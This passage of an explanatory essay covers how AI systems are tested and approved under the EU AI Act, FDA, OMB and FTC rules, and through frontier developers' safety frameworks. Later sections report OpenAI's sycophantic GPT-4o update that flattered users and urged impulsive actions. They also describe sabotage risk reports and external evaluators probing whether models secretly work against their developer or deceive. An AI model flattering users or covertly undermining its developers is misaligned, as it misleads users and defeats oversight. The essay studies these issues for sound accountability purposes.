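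Article 72 could make up for some of this. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, so that they can tell whether it still complies. Much of that data would have to come from customers, but the article exempts police forces' sensitive operational data. The company that made a facial recognition system may therefore be among the last to learn that it keeps leading police to stop the wrong people.

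General-purpose models fit awkwardly into a scheme built around intended uses. If a college adapts a general chatbot to mark exams, the college can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the testing duties that follow. The company behind the chatbot must then give the college documentation, information about the system's known failures, and enough technical access to test it. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could put such a restriction in its terms and leave the college to test the system without that information or access.

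### Testing on the public, with permission

The Act also provides a way to learn a success rate that only real use would reveal. The amended *Article 60*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a provider test a high-risk system in real conditions before it goes on the market. The provider must submit a plan describing the test's aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the organisers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

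These conditions resemble several of van de Poel's, and they would exclude a pilot like Rite Aid's. They are weaker in one respect, because a plan counts as approved if the national authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out silent approval. An understaffed authority could therefore let an experiment on the public begin without having read the plan.

A test may last up to six months, with one extension of another six. That would have been enough for Amsterdam's welfare pilot, but it would be too short for harms that take longer to appear, such as the interval cancers in the Swedish breast screening trial, which took up to two years. Trials of medical devices have their own rules. A company testing software that predicts who will repay a five-year loan would have to stop long before it knew how often the software was right.

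### What the digital omnibus postponed

Almost none of these duties to test before sale apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Its stated reasons are that the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

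The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, and the omnibus did not change that chapter's start date. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is hard to see whom the duty could bind in the meantime. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that sells the first copy of an exam program in November 2027 could still be selling the program untested in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

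This exemption gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid changing them. A provider that discovers a serious fault might have to redesign the system to correct it, and the redesign would subject the provider to every duty it had avoided. Because the exemption depends only on the system's design, a company could also start selling an old system to different customers without having to test it on them.

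The omnibus also made real-world testing available for more products and narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, but it left the core testing rules unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. That may well be true of the documentation, but the Act could still demand too little on accuracy, because a small company could spend months on paperwork and remain free to choose a low accuracy threshold.

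### As good as an older device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence for medical devices before they are sold. It clears most AI devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and if the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

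The older device serves as the standard instead of a fixed success rate. This has the advantage of comparing a product with something doctors already use, but it does not show that the older device was good. Small losses could also add up. If the FDA let each new device have a sensitivity two percentage points below the previous one's, a line of products that began at 95% could fall to 85% after five generations.

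A device with no suitable predecessor can go through the "De Novo" procedure, in which the FDA weighs its benefits and risks directly. DermaSensor, the skin cancer device for family doctors, took this route in 2024. The FDA allowed its use before anyone had a reliable success rate for groups with few melanomas in the original studies. But it required the maker to do further testing after release on patients who represented the American population, including those groups.

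FDA authorisation of an AI device does not guarantee that a buyer can find a clinical study of it. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%, and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covered 903 devices. About 56% had a reported clinical performance study at the time of authorisation, and for 24% the documents explicitly stated that no such study had been done.

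The FDA may have seen other evidence for these devices, such as laboratory tests, and some of the devices, such as those that sharpen images, hardly need a clinical study. But a hospital cannot assume from FDA clearance alone that anyone has measured how a device performs on patients.

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports are a poor measure of how often a classifier is wrong, because nobody may connect a late cancer diagnosis with a label the classifier gave two years earlier. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect when it declines, but this request created no new duty. In December 2025, the agency made it easier for makers to support applications with data from ordinary care by no longer requiring records that identify individual patients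 in every case.

Some medical software doesn't need FDA review. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so a mole classifier still needs authorisation. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors. It had previously expected exempt programs to offer a choice of recommendations, but it said it would not enforce device rules against some programs that offer only one, where only one is clinically appropriate.

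The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the program's mistakes. A doctor can do this if the program cites a guideline and applies it to three facts about the patient. Relying on the doctor is much less convincing when the doctor is busy and has learned to trust the program, and nobody has to measure how often such doctors notice a bad recommendation.

### Agencies that test their own systems

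Since April 2026, American federal agencies have had to test any AI they put to "high-impact" use, meaning that its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, set the rules a year earlier in memorandum M-25-21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the testing requirement carries over from the Biden administration.

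An agency must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor will not reveal the code or the model, the agency must still test the system, for example by sending it questions and checking the answers.

The agency also has to write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with its existing process. Article 9 of the EU's Act does not require this comparison. A reviewer who did not work on the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must continue monitoring the system after deployment and safely stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum requirements.

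OMB sets no success rate, and the reviewer works for the same agency as the people who want the system. There are also three ways around the requirements:

- An agency can run a pilot of "limited scale and duration" if its chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out "when possible", and the usual safeguards apply only "where practicable". OMB gives no maximum length, whereas Europe's limit is a year.
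- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.
- The agency can decide that a use is not high-impact after all.

Intelligence agencies are exempt altogether. Most other agencies must at least publish a list of their AI uses every year, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes pilots in that list. The Defense Department doesn't have to submit a list.

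Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by then or shortly afterwards. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It had also moved four others out of deployment. NASA said that its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

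Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy decided that two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency that has not finished testing a system has an obvious reason to decide that it is not high-impact.

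Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security uses a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify, with which officers photograph people and search for a match. The public would want to know how often the app returns false matches.

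Even a complete inventory would leave most of Robbins's question open, because an agency can report that it tested a system without reporting how often the system was right. M-25-21 makes it harder to use a system without knowing anything about how well it works, but an official may still approve one with a poor success rate.

### Evidence for a claim

A company outside these regulated fields may have no duty to test its product until it advertises how well the product works. The FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of getting the evidence, and what happens to customers if the claim is false. A seller who claims a particular level of proof, such as "tests show 98% accuracy", needs at least that proof.

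In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, which is little better than guessing if half the texts are by people. According to the complaint, the developers had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it for use on blog posts and other everyday text.

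The settlement, which became final in August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. That evidence has to support the claim as customers would understand it. A test on academic essays could support "98% accurate on academic essays", but not a promise of the same accuracy to people who want to check a blog post. The FTC thus treated an accuracy claim that ignored distribution shift as deceptive, and it did not need a special law about AI to do so.

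Under this approach, a vendor that never measured its product can avoid trouble by making no claim about it, as Rite Aid's first supplier did. The FTC pursued Rite Aid on different legal grounds, arguing that its use of the system was unfair to customers. Both kinds of case usually begin after the product is in use and has already harmed the people it misjudged.

### Early access to frontier models

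The newest American rules concern the most capable general-purpose models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, argues that the administration now has a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this may doubt that it is free to refuse a government request.

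No law makes a developer apply for permission, so the administration is right that this is not licensing in the narrow sense. But the government has shown that it can keep a product off the market, which is licensing in a wider sense. A formal licence might even suit developers better, because an applicant can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

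The framework's tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. They don't measure the kind of success rate Robbins had in mind. A model that gave wrong tax advice half the time could pass easily, and skill at hacking could make a model fail however good its tax advice was. Some of these tests can draw on classified knowledge, so the government may be the only body able to run them. But knowing that the government has examined a model doesn't help an accountancy firm decide whether to trust it with a client's tax return.

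## How should test results decide whether a system is used?

None of these laws tells a hospital what test result would justify using its mole classifier. The hospital can reach a defensible decision in seven steps:

1. State the system's function and operating conditions.
2. Choose what to compare the system with.
3. Fix a release threshold before anyone sees the results.
4. Test the system under the stated conditions.
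5. If it passes, use it only under those conditions.
6. Monitor it, and set in advance the result that will stop its use.
7. Test it again after each change.

### Before the test

The classifier labels photographs of lesions as malignant or harmless, and a biopsy or two years of follow-up shows whether a label was right. Suppose the hospital plans to use it on adults whom family doctors refer to its skin clinic, where nurses take the photographs and a fifth of the lesions are malignant. If the classifier can't analyse a photograph, a dermatologist sees the patient.

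The right comparison is normally with current practice. The hospital's dermatologists currently label the lesions, and the hospital found by following up several thousand past patients that they detect 88% of cancers and clear 95% of harmless lesions. If the hospital insisted on a classifier that never missed a cancer, its patients would stay with dermatologists who miss 12% of cancers. If the classifier would only advise the dermatologists, the hospital should compare dermatologists who see the classifier's labels with dermatologists who don't.

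A system can make fewer errors of one kind than present practice and more of the other, so the hospital needs a way to add them up. The expected harm per lesion is

b(1 − s)M + (1 − b)(1 − c)F

where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, M the harm of a missed cancer and F the harm of a false alarm. The first half of the sum is the chance that a lesion is malignant and the system misses it, multiplied by how bad that is. The second half does the same for false alarms.

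Only the ratio of M to F affects the comparison, so the hospital can count a false alarm as one point of harm. Suppose it counts a missed cancer as 20 points. In 10,000 lesions, the dermatologists miss 240 cancers and raise 400 false alarms, for a total of 5,200 points. The hospital then writes down 5,200 as its release threshold. It will use the classifier only if a pessimistic reading of the test gives a total below that.

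### Reading the result

The hospital runs a silent trial on 1,000 lesions from its own clinic. The classifier finds 190 of 200 cancers and clears 720 of 800 harmless lesions. The confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 91% to 97%, so the hospital should allow for up to 18 missed cancers in every 200, rather than the 10 it saw. The interval for its specificity is about 88% to 92%.

The table shows the points of harm in 10,000 lesions. The pessimistic column uses the lower end of both intervals, and the optimistic column uses the upper end.

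| Points for a missed cancer | Dermatologists | Classifier, pessimistic | Classifier, as measured | Classifier, optimistic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 1,164 | 900 | 702 | Fail |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,884 | 1,300 | 918 | Inconclusive |
| 20 | 5,200 | 4,584 | 2,800 | 1,728 | Pass |

At 20 points, the classifier passes. At 5 points, it does better than the dermatologists as measured but worse on the pessimistic reading, so the result is inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the same three verdicts in RISED and got inconclusive results even with a sample of 4,096 people.

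An inconclusive result does not justify using the classifier. The hospital can keep its present practice or run a larger test, whose size it should fix in advance. If the scores stayed the same, 4,000 lesions would be just enough for the classifier to pass at 5 points.

The hospital in this example knows its dermatologists' success rate from thousands of patients. If it had measured them only on the same 200 cancers as the classifier, luck could have affected their score too, and the hospital would need to compare the two case by case, as with two versions of a program. If the classifier found 22 cancers that the dermatologists missed, and they found 8 that it missed, its measured advantage would be 7 percentage points, but a true advantage anywhere from about 2 to 12 points would be plausible.

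### Who should set the costs?

The same test result led to three different verdicts, depending on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Testing cannot determine that number. A missed melanoma may spread and kill someone. A false alarm usually means a biopsy, a small scar and some anxious weeks, but it also takes an appointment from another patient who may have cancer.

System designers judge how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, whether or not they state it. DERM, for example, might label a lesion as melanoma at a probability of 5%. At that probability there are 19 harmless lesions for each melanoma, so the label makes sense only if missing a melanoma is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

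The vendor should not choose the number, because it profits if the system passes. The hospital's finance department has the opposite bias if it pays for the biopsies. Patients have the best claim to choose, because they will live with the errors, but doctors should first explain what each error usually leads to. The citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explanation suggest that the public can handle this kind of question.

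On the pessimistic reading, the classifier does less harm than the dermatologists if a missed cancer is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. People who put the ratio at 15 and people who put it at 100 can therefore both accept the classifier without agreeing on an exact number. The hospital should publish this break-even ratio so that anyone who disagrees with its choice of 20 can see whether their own ratio would change the decision.

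The sum also doesn't show who is harmed. If the classifier detects only 75% of cancers in patients with darker skin, and each missed cancer counts for 20 points, it does about twice as much harm to them as the dermatologists do, even if its overall total is lower. The hospital should repeat the calculation for each group it has reason to worry about, and should not use the classifier on a group if the test included too few of its members to tell.

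### After release

A pass applies only to the clinic that the hospital described. Suppose the hospital wants to put the classifier in a pharmacy where 2% of lesions are malignant, and the dermatologists would be just as accurate there. Because there are so few cancers to find, the break-even ratio rises from about 10 to about 120. It could therefore be reasonable to approve the classifier for the clinic but reject it for the pharmacy.

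In the clinic, the hospital needs a stopping rule, a result fixed in advance that ends or suspends use of the classifier. It could follow up a random 500 of the lesions the classifier clears, closely enough to find any cancer among them. About 7 of the 500 will be malignant if the classifier works as well as it did in the test, and about 16 if its sensitivity has fallen to 88%, the same as the dermatologists'.

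Suppose the rule is to stop at 14 missed cancers. A classifier that works as tested would trigger the rule in about one in 100 such checks. One whose sensitivity had fallen to 88% would trigger it about three times in four, and one that had fallen to 80% would almost always trigger it. The hospital can act as soon as the fourteenth missed cancer is found, since later results cannot lower the count.

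Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule, preferably not the manager who bought the system. Officials in Michigan had plenty of warnings about their fraud software, but no rule required anyone to switch it off after a certain number of its findings were overturned.

The hospital should test again whenever the vendor updates the software, the clinic buys a new camera or someone changes the classifier's alarm threshold. It can reuse its old photographs to test a software update, as long as the vendor has never seen them, but testing a new camera requires photographs taken with that camera.

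### Good scores and a bad release

In April 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the measurements and released the update on 25 April.

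The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the release the wrong decision.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already working on tests that would. The company had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. Asking users whether they liked the resulting model was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery.

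OpenAI announced that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates early.

These changes address the main mistake, which was having no rule for what to do when testers' doubts conflicted with the scores. One tester's unease should not block a release indefinitely, since somebody will dislike almost any change. A workable rule would delay the release until somebody had turned the doubt into something a test could measure, such as how often the model praises a bad business plan. Monitoring worked better than testing here, and OpenAI acted within days, but the flattery was obvious. Users would have taken much longer to notice slightly worse tax advice.

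### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The most advanced developers also link releases to test results in written rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. The mole classifier needs a high score to be released, but under these frameworks, if a model scores highly on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model with "high" capability in such an area, and during development for one with "critical" capability.

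Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The hospital showed the same caution when it used the pessimistic end of its interval.

A developer needs to monitor its safeguards as well as its models, because a safeguard protects people only where it is running. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations for the first eleven months. The tests had led to the right decision, which was to use the filters, but nobody had checked that they were running everywhere.

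The frameworks are also mostly voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

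Under Anthropic's argument, a developer compares its model with what rivals will release anyway, so its standard drops whenever a rival becomes careless. The hospital compares its classifier with dermatologists, whose success rate does not fall when another hospital buys a bad classifier. If every developer reasons this way, each can correctly say that stopping alone would achieve little, while together they do something none of them would have defended at the start. The argument is a good reason to want rules that bind all developers at once, but it also means that the company is no longer committed to stopping alone after a bad test result.

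### Arguing that a system is safe

Meeting a threshold doesn't show that the test was relevant. A safety case is meant to fill this gap with a structured argument, backed by evidence at each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms.

In a safety case for the mole classifier, the hospital might claim that using it in this clinic will do less harm than current practice. That claim depends on several others: that the classifier detects at least 91% of cancers, that the test lesions resemble those the clinic will see, that staff act on its alarms, and that the clinic would notice if its performance got worse. The silent trial supports the first two claims but provides no evidence for the third. A hospital that checked only whether the classifier met the 91% threshold might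 overlook this gap.

The weakness of safety cases is that people usually write them after deciding that the system is safe. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed the dangers it was supposed to reveal.

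AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. The August 2026 edition raised the estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. Such ratings are hard to use as a stopping rule unless the company also says which rating would make it stop.

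A safety case sets out its reasoning, so an outsider can find the weak step. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

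METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the report alone. Unless Anthropic had better evidence that it left out of the report, its position resembles that of Clifford's shipowner when the ship arrives safely. The review led Anthropic to plan changes to the report but came too late to affect the release.

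### When the seller runs the test

A vendor that tests its own product can get a flattering result without lying. It can use sharp photographs, choose a convenient definition of success, or stop testing when the score looks good. Suppose a bad classifier has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the vendor retests it on new lesions after each failure, the classifier has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

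The hospital can avoid most of this by collecting the lesions itself, keeping them from the vendor and paying for the test. Outsiders cannot do the same for the most advanced language models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a developer's own staff are using a model, long before release. Many of these risks also depend on how well the company monitors the model. On this view, developers need to decide separately whether to use a model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

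In autumn 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
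| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
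| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first assessment from inside Anthropic, only free use of the company's models.

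Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR's critical review of the February risk report is some evidence that social ties have not silenced it, but the review does not address the objection about authority.

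Secrecy has already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

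OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

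*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that are stronger on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

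Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend when evaluators find that a model already in use misleads its users, who need the warning while the company works on a fix.

Evaluators can have some effect without the power to stop a release. When METR and Redwood Research tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents in 2026, they found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all of them for its most capable models, but that depended on OpenAI choosing to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer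 could give the findings more influence by stating in advance which ones would delay a release and who would have to agree before it went ahead.

### What if people game the threshold?

Critics can point out that people can meet a threshold without improving the system. A vendor that knows the hospital's test can train its classifier on similar photographs until it passes, even if the classifier gets no better at detecting cancer in general. If it still fails, the vendor's managers can press the hospital to lower the threshold. They could also seek a pass by changing the harm assigned to an error, without changing how many errors the hospital will accept. In the earlier table, raising the harm of a missed cancer from 5 points to 20 turned an inconclusive result into a pass.

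Secret test cases make the first kind of gaming harder, especially if the hospital replaces some of them each year. The hospital can also treat the threshold as necessary but not sufficient, so that a doctor who notices something odd can still delay the use of a system that has passed. OpenAI adopted a similar principle after withdrawing its update.

Pressure to move the threshold is harder to resist, but having no threshold would not help. The hospital would still have to decide whether to use the system, and whoever argued most persuasively after seeing the results would in effect set the standard. If the threshold is written down, people can at least see when it changes. When Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, for example, critics could compare the new policy with the old one.

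Some changes are also justified. If a new drug cured most late melanomas, a missed cancer would do less harm, and the hospital should assign it fewer points. The hospital should publish the new number and the reason for it before the next test, and apply it only from that test on. A classifier that failed under the old threshold would have to pass the new one on lesions it had not seen.
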